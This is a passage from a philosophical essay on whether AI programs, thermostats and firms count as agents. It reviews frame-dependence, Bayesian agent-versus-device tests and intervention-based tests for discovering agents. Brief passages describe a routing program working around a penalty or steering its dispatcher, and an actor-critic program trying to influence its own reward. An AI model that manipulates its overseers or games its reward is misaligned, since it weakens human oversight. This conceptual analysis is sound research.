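### Forethought and self-reflection

Humanists object that the theory's concept of an actor leaves out everything that makes a person an agent. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who said that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan argues that being an agent means acting with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, which machines cannot currently do. She also objects to calling what people do with AI "collaboration", because the word suggests partners of similar status, and she wants people to keep AI under control as a tool for their own purposes.

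Her list closely matches one by the psychologist Albert Bandura, which *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks* (Engen, Pickering and Walland, 2016) reviews. Intentionality here means choosing how to act with a future course of action in mind, and forethought includes setting goals and anticipating outcomes. Self-reactiveness is roughly keeping oneself on course, and self-reflection is examining one's own thoughts and conduct.

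Margaryan states that machines lack these features, but doesn't say how to test for them. Forethought and self-reactiveness show up at least partly in behaviour. An AI agent that runs a broken experiment to find out what to try next, as OpenAI's agents do, seems to have a modest amount of both. It is much harder to observe whether a machine examines its own motives, or has any that its makers and users didn't give it. Engen and colleagues think that machines have no self-generated intentions but still have some agency, which depends on what they can do, how freely they can do it and whom they can influence. A sensor with one fixed task has very little agency compared with a program that posts propaganda on Twitter while posing as a person.

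Margaryan's standard may also be too high for people. Rammert, drawing on the sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann, suggests that only about five per cent of what people do involves reflected intentions, and that most of the rest is routine. The figure is surely rough, but a driver making her thousandth delivery probably doesn't reflect much on what she is doing. A humanist can answer that she could stop and reflect if a child ran into the road, and that agency is the capacity to do so, whether or not she is using it. That is a fair answer, but it means that one can't tell who is an agent just by watching an ordinary day's work.

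Margaryan's definition counts none of the firm's programs as agents, and Latour's counts all of them as actors. The council officer could not tell from either definition whether the routing program will work around a penalty for using the street with the school.

### Who answers for a shared action

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson starts from the premise that if an action needs several participants, human or not, all of them carry it out together. A student who finds a book through a library's online catalogue, for example, does so jointly with the database and the software. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) extends the idea of shared action to moral responsibility, which he argues also belongs to the whole group.

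Hanson imagines two people who plan a murder. One lures the victim into the street and the other runs him over. Hanson accepts that only the two people knew what they were doing and could have chosen otherwise, and he doesn't think the car is responsible by itself. But without the car there would have been no killing to be responsible for, so he concludes that responsibility lies with the killers and the car together.

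The problem with this argument is that it would also make the victim share responsibility for his own murder, since there would have been no killing without him either. Hanson lets one leave out things that contribute very little, such as the make of the car, or that are always present, such as gravity, but the victim's contribution is neither small nor constant. The argument gives no reason to think that everything an action requires must share responsibility for it.

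Hanson also argues that his view explains why responsibility grows. A girl has some responsibility when she rides a bicycle, more when she learns to drive, and an enormous amount if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. She is the same person throughout, so Hanson thinks the difference must come from what she is joined to. But one can say more simply that she is responsible for taking care to avoid whatever harm she could do, and a president could do more harm than a cyclist.

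Hanson is more persuasive in answering the objection that things can't be responsible because nobody punishes them. He replies that a court decides who is guilty before it decides on a sentence, so being punished can't be what makes someone responsible. He adds that some penalties work by breaking up a combination. A court that suspends a licence separates a driver from a car, and a parent who confiscates a toy separates it from the child who was hitting people with it. The council could similarly close the school's street to vans at certain hours, which would work whether or not anybody thinks a van can be guilty.

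Spreading responsibility over a whole network may help people escape it. Hanson thinks that when a system learns, it may become impossible to say which part did what, and that the only recourse then is to hold the whole system responsible. A manager who had set an impossible delivery target could use this argument to shift blame to the drivers, the map data and the program, all of which did contribute. Timaite and Castelle see the same danger in calling AI models agents. Companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the developers to an opaque neural network. They think giving models legal personhood would invite "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their products do.

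This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are false. What contributed to an accident is a separate question from who is responsible for it. Under vicarious liability, the law already makes an employer pay for some of the harm that an employee does at work, even though the employee makes her own decisions. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholars who think this rule could cover AI agents too. If it does, a firm could admit that its routing program is an agent and still have to pay for the damage. The manager escapes responsibility only if everyone also assumes that only the one who acts is responsible, and neither Hanson nor Latour needs to assume that.

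### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle themselves see agency as something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, as part of holding them to account, not as a property of a system. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and conclude that it makes no sense to say that AI models have increasing agency. They think researchers should instead ask when people start treating something as an agent.

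Researchers can study whom or what people regard as an agent. Grammar can give clues, since some languages mark a boy who throws a rock differently from a boy who falls over. Timaite and Castelle also mention an experiment with ChatGPT after which some participants described the program as agent-like in a questionnaire and others did not, although all had used the same kind of program.

Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions that AI researchers published between 1993 and 1997, using a scheme by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers whether others praise or blame the agent, and what they think it has a right or a duty to do. All six definitions included control and design,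 but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included anticipating others' reactions or any kind of accountability.

That is a fair criticism of the definitions if one wants to know whom to blame. But the scheme also undermines the claim that agency is *only* attributed. Whether a program can anticipate a dispatcher's reaction doesn't depend on what she thinks of it. Suppose two dispatchers use the program that scores lists by actual driving times, and one calls it a colleague and the other a calculator. If they strike out the same routes, the program will learn to steer them both in the same way. Flexibility can also increase, for example when a new version predicts their reactions better, so it is vague but not meaningless to say that this version has "more agency".

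Attributions matter instead because the dispatchers are part of the firm, and what they believe about the program changes what they do. The dispatcher who thinks of it as a colleague may check its lists less carefully, which would change how the firm as a whole behaves. Anyone trying to predict the firm should therefore find out what its staff think the program is, as well as what the program does.

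In 2025, Timaite and Castelle said the year would almost certainly not be "the year of the AI agent". They observed that it would sound absurd to ask whether people would blame an AI agent, consider it truly answerable or exchange gifts with it. By August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were nevertheless relying heavily on AI agents. People can evidently hand over a lot of work to programs without expecting them to answer for the results. Timaite and Castelle could reply that these programs still aren't agents in their sense, but that sense is of little help to a manager who wants to predict what the programs will do next.

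### From description to prediction

Actor–network theorists mostly write about past events and don't promise much more. Latour (1999) calls the approach "more a method" for following actors as they build their own worlds than an alternative theory of society. Forecasting poorly would not count against it as a method for writing case studies. But someone who uses it to argue that the distinction between tools and agents is useless has to show that people can predict just as well without the distinction.

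Suppose the biologists of St Brieuc Bay had tried again and announced that anyone caught dredging the protected area would lose his boat. Fishermen who heard about this would probably have stayed away, and those who didn't would have carried on as before. The announcement would have had no effect on the larvae, though a different kind of collector might have. We would not expect this difference from a vocabulary that treats both failures as betrayals, but we would from the definition of an agent as a system that would act otherwise if it *learned* that the results of its actions had changed.

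Callon's study can help readers see where a plan might fail, but not whether or when it will. It shows how a plan can fail when people treat a few cases as representative of many. If the delivery firm tries out a new program on six vans whose drivers volunteered, for example, a reader of Callon will ask whether the other thirty-four drivers will follow it too.

In 2008 Rammert wrote that designers rarely gave technical systems much freedom of choice, but he forecast that loosely coupled programs with more autonomy might become a new model for design. This forecast has held up well. However, he seems to have based it on developments in robotics laboratories and video-game studios, and someone who kept the distinction between tools and agents could have made the same forecast from the same observations.

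Latour's speed bump comes closest to giving the council officer a prediction she could use. According to a FutureLearn course text, a driver who might not slow down to protect people will slow down for a bump to protect his suspension. So the officer can expect a bump outside the school to slow the vans even if nobody at the firm cares about the children. But she is assuming that the drivers know what a bump does to a van and want to avoid it. A driverless van whose program had no information about bumps or suspension would hit the bump at full speed. And if the bump makes the route slower, the managers may send the vans down the next street, and she can foresee this only because she knows that they watch the cost per parcel.

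## Whether agency depends on where the boundary is drawn

The dispatcher's program and the calculator were tools on their own but parts of larger agents, so whether an observer was looking at a tool or an agent depended on where she drew the boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this holds for agency in general. In their view, people have to make several "arbitrary" choices, which together form a reference frame, before they can say whether a system is an agent. If so, the council officer who wants the vans to slow down could turn the routing program from a tool into an agent just by describing it differently.

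### Four choices

In steps, the argument is:

1. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to that goal.
2. Whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a choice the observer makes.
3. So whether it is an agent depends on the observer's choices.
4. Those choices are arbitrary.

Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr to show that boundaries depend on a choice. A stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Likewise, an engineer can draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, in which case the earlier layers belong to the environment.

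It is easy to tell that a bird flapping its wings is the source of its own actions, and that a wrecking ball knocking over a wall is not, since the push came from outside. Harder cases need a causal model, a diagram of the variables that matter and how they affect each other. The same system may contain an agent in one model and none in another because the modellers included different variables.

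One can attribute a goal to almost anything. One could say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° has the goal of outputting 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Computer scientists who infer goals from behaviour face a stricter version of this problem, because a system that valued every outcome equally would have no reason to choose one action over another, so any behaviour is consistent with that goal. To rule out such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help predict behaviour.

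Whether a system counts as adaptive depends on which changes the observer counts. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. An observer who counts any change in output will call this adaptive, but one who looks for a change in the rule that determines the output will not, because the thermostat applies the same rule every day.

These examples make the second premise hard to deny. But step 3 means only that people have to make choices before they can say whether a system is an agent. It doesn't follow that every system would count as an agent under some choices and not under others. The choices also constrain one another. For example, someone who puts the dispatcher outside the boundary can't then count her corrections as the program's way of adapting.

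Step 4 has the least support. The examples show that several choices are often plausible, but some may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest one from Dennett, which is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. If that is a good principle, the choice is not arbitrary in the ordinary sense.

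### Whether relative means arbitrary

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency is frame-dependent, it is a property of the observer's perspective and "could no longer serve as an objective feature of a system."

This assumes that nothing can be both relative to a frame and objective, but speed is both. A van may be moving at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road and at zero relative to another van beside it. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, and the first is clearly the one that matters to a child crossing the road. Similarly, once someone has specified the boundary, it may be a fact that the system inside it adapts to changes in the results of its actions.

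The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have a formula for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a general formula for converting claims about agency. Abel and colleagues leave even the exact definition of a frame to later work. A relative property can be objective, as speed is, but whether agency is also objective depends on whether there are good tests for it.

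Kagan and colleagues prefer to look at how a system processes information. Their Class I systems react to each input without memory. Class II systems have a memory, but combine past and present inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. They think every agent must belong to Class III, though not everything in Class III has to be an agent.

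This proposal still needs a boundary. A routing program that applies a fixed rule all year is not in Class III, but the program and its programmers together are in Class III if the programmers revise it every month in response to its performance. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a system and its environment is fuzzy, especially when one system works inside another. Classifying simple devices also still takes some judgement. The paper lists "on/off" thermostats as examples of Class I and "bang bang" thermostats as examples of Class II, although engineers often use the two names for the same thing.

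Some boundaries have better physical grounds than others. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) compares finding where an agent ends in a computer program with asking whether the United States and Canada are separate when people and goods constantly cross the border. It concludes that there is no hard separation, but that people draw lines around parts that are relatively connected and stable.

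*Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) turns this idea into a measurement in a very simple model. Two regions, an "agent" and its environment, influence each other, and the agent also feeds back on itself. The study measures how integrated each candidate system is, which is roughly how far the whole does something that its parts would not do separately. Near the point where the model's behaviour changes abruptly, the agent alone was more integrated than the agent and environment together if the link between them was weak, but less integrated if the link was strong.

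An observer could have similar grounds for treating a dispatcher and her program as one system when each keeps responding to the other, and as two when she only collects a list from it in the morning. Integration is only one possible criterion, and someone has to choose it, but after that the strength of the link determines whether the dispatcher and program count as one system or two.

Some systems partly draw their own boundaries, as the delivery firm does when it decides whom to employ. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) mentions such systems but treats their boundaries as a separate problem from how an action begins. It also points out that researchers may have different levels of agency in mind. Philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually mean a more demanding kind than people who only want to know whether a goal helps to explain behaviour. Two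 observers who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may therefore agree about its boundary and its behaviour, and differ only on how much an agent must be able to do.

Describing a system with a different boundary does not change what the system does. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) makes this point about reinforcement learning. Once a programmer has fixed the form in which a program stores what it learns, many learning algorithms behave identically wherever an observer draws the line between agent and environment. But many mathematical analyses of these algorithms rest on assumptions that hold with one boundary and fail with another, even when the algorithm and the problem are the same. Jiang therefore developed an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees do not depend on the boundary. People who can't do the same for a claim about agency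 can at least say which boundary they are using.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from a system whose inputs and outputs are already clear, so their test begins after someone has drawn the boundary. They call a non-agent a device, meaning a system best described by a rule from inputs to outputs. An observer watches what the system does and compares how well a goal and a rule explain it. Before seeing anything, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of ½ each. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives:

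P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

They tried this out in a grid world, a simple maze on a computer screen. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right, and there are balloons in four colours. An agent is trying to reach one of the balloons, though it may make mistakes. A device reacts to its last move and whatever is in the cell ahead (a wall, an empty space or a balloon).

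We can calculate both probabilities on the right of the formula one move at a time. Suppose the triangle has been in a context *n* times and made a particular move *k* of those times. If it is a device, the probability that it makes that move the next time it is in that context is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4). Each move therefore has a probability of ¼ in a new context, and a habit becomes easier to predict the longer it lasts.

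For an agent, the observer works out which moves would be best for reaching a given balloon. If *b* of the first *n* moves were best, the next move has a probability of (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being best. When several moves tie for best, they share that probability, and the other moves share the rest. The observer does this for each of the four balloons and averages the results.

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each in a new context and each the single best move towards the red balloon. A device would make these moves with probability (¼)¹⁰, or about one in a million. For an agent heading for the red balloon, the probability is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 10/11 = 1/11. Since red is one of four possible goals, this contributes 1/44 to the average over goals, and the other goals can only add to it. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore above 0.999.

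At the other extreme, the triangle might push against the same wall ten times. The context never changes, and the move isn't the best one for any of the balloons. If the triangle is a device, the probability of these ten moves is ¼ × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13, or 1/286. If it is an agent and each balloon has one best move, the probability is 1/11 × (⅓)¹⁰, because the agent would have to make a mistake every time and pick the same one of three wrong moves. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 0.0004.

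A third case is less clear. If the triangle moves ten steps down a straight corridor with only one balloon at the far end, each move is the best one for reaching the balloon, but each also repeats a habit in a single context.

| Ten moves | Probability if an agent | Probability if a device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best move towards one balloon, each time in a new context | At least 0.023 | 0.00000095 | Above 0.999 |
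| Pushing against one wall | 0.0000015 | 0.0035 | About 0.0004 |
| Straight down a corridor towards one balloon | 0.023 | 0.0035 | About 0.87 |

The result also depends on the observer's starting probability. Someone who thinks agents are rare might start by giving "agent" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5. After the ten best moves in new contexts, she would still put it above 0.99, so her starting probability hardly matters. After the ten moves down the corridor, she would put it at only about 0.06. Her starting probability decides this case, but she could reduce its influence by waiting to see what the triangle does at the next corner.

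In the experiments, a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device, as was one that followed the walls. A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was almost certainly an agent. One that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon was also almost certainly an agent, even though 36 steps would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach by following any simple rule. Neither description fitted a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps well, and the probability that it was an agent was 0.08.

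For one path, whether the triangle counted as an agent depended on the observer's assumptions. The triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the observer assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout, a rule explained the path better. If she allowed for an occasional change of goal, she could be nearly certain that the triangle was an agent. This is a clear case of frame-dependence, but the observer has a reason to prefer the second assumption, because it made the observed path far more probable than either the single goal or the rule did.

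In other places the choice does look arbitrary. Orseau and colleagues consider ranking devices by how much computing they need to produce the behaviour. This could make everything look like an agent, since the calculations an agent needs for planning would not count against it. To correct for this, they suggest handicapping agents, for example by doubling the penalty for complicated goals, but nothing about the systems seems to make double the right amount.

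The simulator also lets an experimenter dictate the triangle's moves, so a triangle that the test counts as an agent may be just a marker that somebody is moving towards a balloon. The test correctly detects a goal behind the moves, but it doesn't show whose goal it is. Similarly, someone who recorded only a van's position would infer a goal from its path and might attribute the driver's goal to the van.

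The test also doesn't distinguish planning from looking up an answer. Part of the Go program AlphaGo, its policy network, responds to the position on the board without searching through future moves. Explaining its play as a device would take a full list of its internal weights. "It wants to win at Go" is far shorter, so by this test the network strongly resembles an agent. The same would be true of the chess program with its stored table of moves. The difference between planning and looking up an answer matters a great deal to someone who is about to change the rules, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to guess the next move.

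### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule they use to choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The test is therefore an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a system to see what the rest does.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it can reach the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

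- Right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right. Now the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. The two figures swap, so left is the better choice. If the mouse learns of the change over repeated trials and starts going left, it passes the test.

Changing the ice instead, so that the mouse slips three times out of four, would also make left the better choice. If the experimenter changed both the ice and the cheese, right would be better again. A mouse that understood its situation would then keep going right, so an experimenter who always made both changes together would learn nothing.

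A stone that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it fails the test because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticise the other test, which compares a goal with a rule. That test considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour is optimal by accident.

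They also object that the older test can't work when there are very few possible actions. Suppose an observer applies the formulas of Orseau and colleagues to the mouse's choices between two actions, and treats every trial as the same context. After ten choices of right, the probability of those moves is 1/11 whether the mouse is an agent or a device. The two probabilities are also equal for any other sequence of choices, so the probability of "agent" stays at exactly ½ however long the observer watches. Moving the cheese could show whether the mouse is an agent or a device.

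As well as a change in behaviour, Kenton and colleagues' test requires the system to stop responding once its actions no longer have any effect. If someone puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves.

This second check separates the two versions of the delivery firm's program. If a bridge closes for good, the program that scores lists as written will produce different lists, even if the drivers have stopped following them. Its response to the closure is therefore not for the sake of the results, and it fails. The other program scores lists by actual driving times. If the drivers ignored all its lists, changing them would not improve their scores, so it passes. The check therefore agrees with the earlier classification of the first program as a tool and the second as an agent.

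Experimenters can use the same kind of check to identify a system's goal. If reaching a square no longer affected whether the mouse got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was, because its position matters to it only as a way to get the cheese. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so there is no further link to cut, and the mouse's choice still depends on where the cheese is.

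### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent by this test, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room instead. An existing thermostat will not adapt, and will keep switching the "heater" on as the room gets colder. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together.

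Both answers are right, but they are useful to different people, because where to draw the boundary depends partly on how long the designers have to respond. A tenant whose heater develops this fault tonight should not wait for the thermostat to correct it. A company that sold cooling units with the same connections for years could expect thermostat makers to change their product.

The result also applies to programs trained by reinforcement learning. Most of these keep a fixed policy after training, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. They conclude that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from whatever created it.

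The words "in general" matter because a program like OpenAI's research agents may learn while it works, after its training has ended, that an action no longer has its usual effect. If it then changes what it does because of the results it expects, it passes the test without counting its makers as part of the system.

For the delivery firm, the lesson is that the plain routing program can fail the test while the program, its programmers and the managers who instruct them pass it together. So the council officer can trust the program to apply a penalty for the school's street, but not the managers to leave the penalty in place. (Whether such tests work for whole groups is a further question.)

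### Three models of one thermometer

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this test's results depend on which variables the modeller includes. They imagine three people who model the making of a thermometer. The first includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. Choosing the blueprint is then the decision, and correct readings are the goal. The second leaves out the blueprint, so making the thermometer becomes the decision. The third leaves out the readings, so choosing the blueprint is still the decision, but the goal is now a certain kind of thermometer.

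These descriptions do not contradict one another, because the variable "thermometer" has a different role in them. In the first model, intervening on it changes how a blueprint is turned into a thermometer. In the second, which has no blueprint, intervening on it changes which kind of thermometer people produce. One can also derive the other descriptions from the first by leaving something out, so moving between them is closer to converting between speeds than to a difference of taste.

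A model can also be wrong about which parts of a system are agents. Some learning programs have two parts: a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor", which picks the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues accurately model such a program as two agents with different goals or, in less detail, as one agent seeking reward. Treating the critic as an agent and the actor as a mechanism is a mistake, though it looks reasonable. The standard analysis of that model implies that the program is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward, when in practice it tries to influence both.

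The program with an actor and a critic is good evidence that the choice of frame is not arbitrary, because someone who relied on the third model for a safety assessment would make a false prediction.

### Which variables count as mechanisms

The test also requires the modeller to sort variables into two types. Ordinary variables stand for things that happen, such as the mouse's choice or its final position. Mechanism variables stand for the rules that connect those things, such as the probability of slipping. An agent is something whose rule changes when other rules change.

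In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. (MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.) Their example is a mouse that notices which side the cheese is on and goes there. A causal diagram of this can use ordinary variables only, or it can also include the rules behind them as mechanism variables. They regard the two diagrams as essentially the same causal model, yet the procedure finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables.

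The procedure returns "no agent" for the first drawing. One could reply that this drawing leaves out the changes the test requires, so the test has not really taken place, but then the result should be "unknown".

Kenton and colleagues offer some guidance for situations that repeat. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the trials, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects a single trial. This distinction is clear enough in a laboratory, but less so on the road. If a bridge closes for three weeks, one modeller may treat the closure as a change in how lists affect driving times. Another may treat it as one more item in the traffic data that the program reads, so that the program is still following the same rule. The criticism is therefore fair, and people who use the test should say which changes they count as changes of rule and how the system could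 find out about them.

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score that can be calculated without mechanism variables. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. For a mouse with two options, the score is 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 if it always does. This fits the earlier point that there is no sharp boundary between tools and agents.

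The score also depends on the choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. If an observer allows "goals" that concern only a system's own outputs, every system that always responds to an input in the same way gets the highest possible score, so measuring how far a language model aims at the text it writes would not be very informative. If the observer leaves out what a system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They recommend reading the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

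The score also reflects only behaviour in conditions the observer has seen. A false goal may predict the system's behaviour well in those conditions, perhaps because it usually coincides with the true goal, but fail in others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish the two goals. The older approach would still be useful for deciding which goals to test.

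Suppose the council officer asks the firm for a year's lists and traffic reports. If she looked only at those records, she could not use the score or the interventions to detect a program that steers its dispatcher, because the dispatcher's reactions are not among the variables. She would also need to know which routes the dispatcher strikes out. Then she could ask the dispatcher to start accepting the tunnel and striking out the bridge, and see whether the program's lists change in response.

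## When a group of people and machines is itself an agent

Suppose the council officer tested the whole dispatch room and found that the drivers, the dispatcher, the managers and the program all select their actions for the results they expect. She still couldn't conclude from this that the firm is an agent. A crowd crossing a railway station at rush hour is made up of agents but isn't itself an agent. If an exit closes, each person heads for another, and we can predict where they will go without supposing that the crowd wants anything.

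What is true of every part may be false of the whole. Each of the firm's forty vans weighs less than three tonnes, but the fleet weighs more. So showing that every part acts with a purpose isn't enough to show that the whole has one. That takes another premise, about how the parts work together. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises one that the philosopher Peter French offered for companies. On French's account, a corporation has an organisation chart and rules for making decisions, which together turn the intentions and acts of individual people into a decision of the corporation. He calls this its internal decision structure.

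The crowd in the station has no such structure. But having one may not be enough to make a group an agent, since a tennis club can have a committee and a rule book and still regularly make decisions that contradict each other.

### List and Pettit's conditions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a fuller answer in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they first state what any agent needs and then argue that groups can have it. An agent must have representational states, such as beliefs, which encode how things are, and motivational states, such as desires, which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to process these states and act on them. List and Pettit think that companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can meet these conditions.

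Their conception of agency is functional, so something counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The delivery firm's map can therefore count as one of the firm's beliefs. If the map shows a bridge as closed, the program will send vans around it and the dispatcher will promise later deliveries, even if one driver has noticed that the bridge is open again. The target for the cost per parcel functions as a desire, and the firm acts on its beliefs and desires through the dispatch room and the budget meeting.

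A group also has to be reasonably consistent. If the map showed the bridge as open but the timetable was based on its being closed, nobody could say which the firm believed. People contradict themselves too, so occasional contradictions don't disqualify a group. But if a group contradicted itself on most questions, it would have no beliefs that anyone could use to predict its behavior.

### Three judges and a contract

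A group that votes and adopts whatever the majority thinks can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) takes an example from legal scholarship, in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a contract and his act breached it. Suppose the judges think as follows.

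| | Was there a contract? | Did the act breach it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent. (Judge C thinks the act would have breached the contract if there had been one.) But the majority's answers together imply that the defendant met both conditions for liability and yet isn't liable.

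If the court votes only on the verdict, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If it votes on the two issues and derives the verdict from the results, which Pettit calls the premise-centred procedure, the defendant loses. Legal writers call this conflict the doctrinal paradox, and the discursive dilemma is the general form of the problem for groups.

Voting only on the verdict doesn't help a court that has to give reasons. To justify finding no liability, it would have to say that there was no contract or that the act didn't breach it, and a majority rejects both reasons. To be consistent, the court must accept liability, deny the contract or deny the breach, and each of these overrules two of the three judges on some question.

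The conflict need not be very rare. A judge can take four consistent positions, one for each pair of answers about the contract and the breach, so three judges can combine them in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. The conflict arises in the six combinations where one judge accepts both premises, another denies only the contract and the third denies only the breach. If all 64 combinations were equally likely, it would arise in 6/64 of cases, or about 9%. Real judges hear the same evidence and probably agree more often, which should lower the figure.

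A different voting rule wouldn't remove the problem if it still counted all members equally and settled each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. List and Pettit proved that when questions depend on one another in this way, no such rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers whatever the members think.

They take the dilemma as evidence that a group's attitudes are more than a sum of its members' attitudes. Suppose Judge C changes her mind about both issues, and now thinks there was a contract but the act didn't breach it. She still votes against liability, so there is still one vote for it and two against. But a majority now denies the breach, so a court that uses the premise-centred procedure will find for the defendant. The verdict has reversed although no judge has changed her opinion about liability, so nobody could work out the verdict from those opinions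 alone.

A group can even accept something that all its members reject. Suppose three managers of the delivery firm agree that it should buy electric vans if diesel will stay expensive, the depot can fit chargers and the bank will lend. Each manager doubts a different condition, so each thinks the firm should not buy the vans. But each condition has two votes in its favour. If the managers vote on the conditions and stick to the results, the firm will order the vans.

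Real managers would probably notice that nobody wanted the vans and think again. A group needs some reason to stick to its procedure. Courts have one, because they publish reasons that other people rely on, and a firm may have one if it has told its bank how it makes investments. (A member can also misreport her view of a premise to get the conclusion she wants, which is a separate weakness.)

A court still depends on its judges, since anyone who knows all their answers and the procedure can calculate the verdict. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List accordingly says that good social science often has to attribute intentional states to groups, but also that group agency has "individualistic" foundations.

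### Intentions "as if"

An individualist can accept all this arithmetic and still deny that the firm wants anything. Fourie credits Manuel Velasquez with the strongest sustained objection. Velasquez argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation carries out and shapes their intentions but has none of its own.

Velasquez later distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which a person has because her beliefs and purposes reside in a conscious mind, from "as-if" intentionality. A group has only the second kind, either because people describe it by analogy with a person or because somebody, often a legislature, declares that others must deal with it as though it had intentions.

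His objection is strongest against those who infer agency from legal status. A dormant company with no staff can own a van and owe tax, but it doesn't select any actions. The law's "as if" is a rule for how to treat the company and doesn't establish whether it has aims.

The objection is weaker against List and Pettit because it depends on the premise that real intentions require consciousness. They deny this, and so does anyone who defines an agent as a system that selects its actions for their expected results. Even if Velasquez is right that no company has a conscious mind, the delivery firm could still be an agent in that sense.

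It is also hard to say which member the order for electric vans originated with. No manager intended the firm to buy them. The individualist can answer that each manager intended to follow the procedure, and that this is the only intention we need. That explains why they signed the order, but it implies that nobody had the aim of buying electric vans, unless the firm did.

A related view is that groups consist of individuals who synchronise their intentions. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one that draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on the evolution of morality. The idea of synchronised intentions fits two people carrying a sofa well, since each intends that they carry it together, but it fits the managers less well, since their intentions about the vans agree with one another but are opposed to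 what the firm does.

According to Fourie, List answers that social scientists represent firms, courts and states as goal-directed agents and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. "Could not" seems too strong, because someone with enough patience could probably explain the firm's purchases by listing what each manager believed and what the rules required. But she would have to start again whenever a manager left, whereas the outsider who expects the firm to react to the price of diesel would not. Calling both descriptions of the firm "as if" also hides a difference between the firm and a rock. Saying that a rock wants to lie still predicts nothing we couldn't already predict from its weight.

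### Companies and computers

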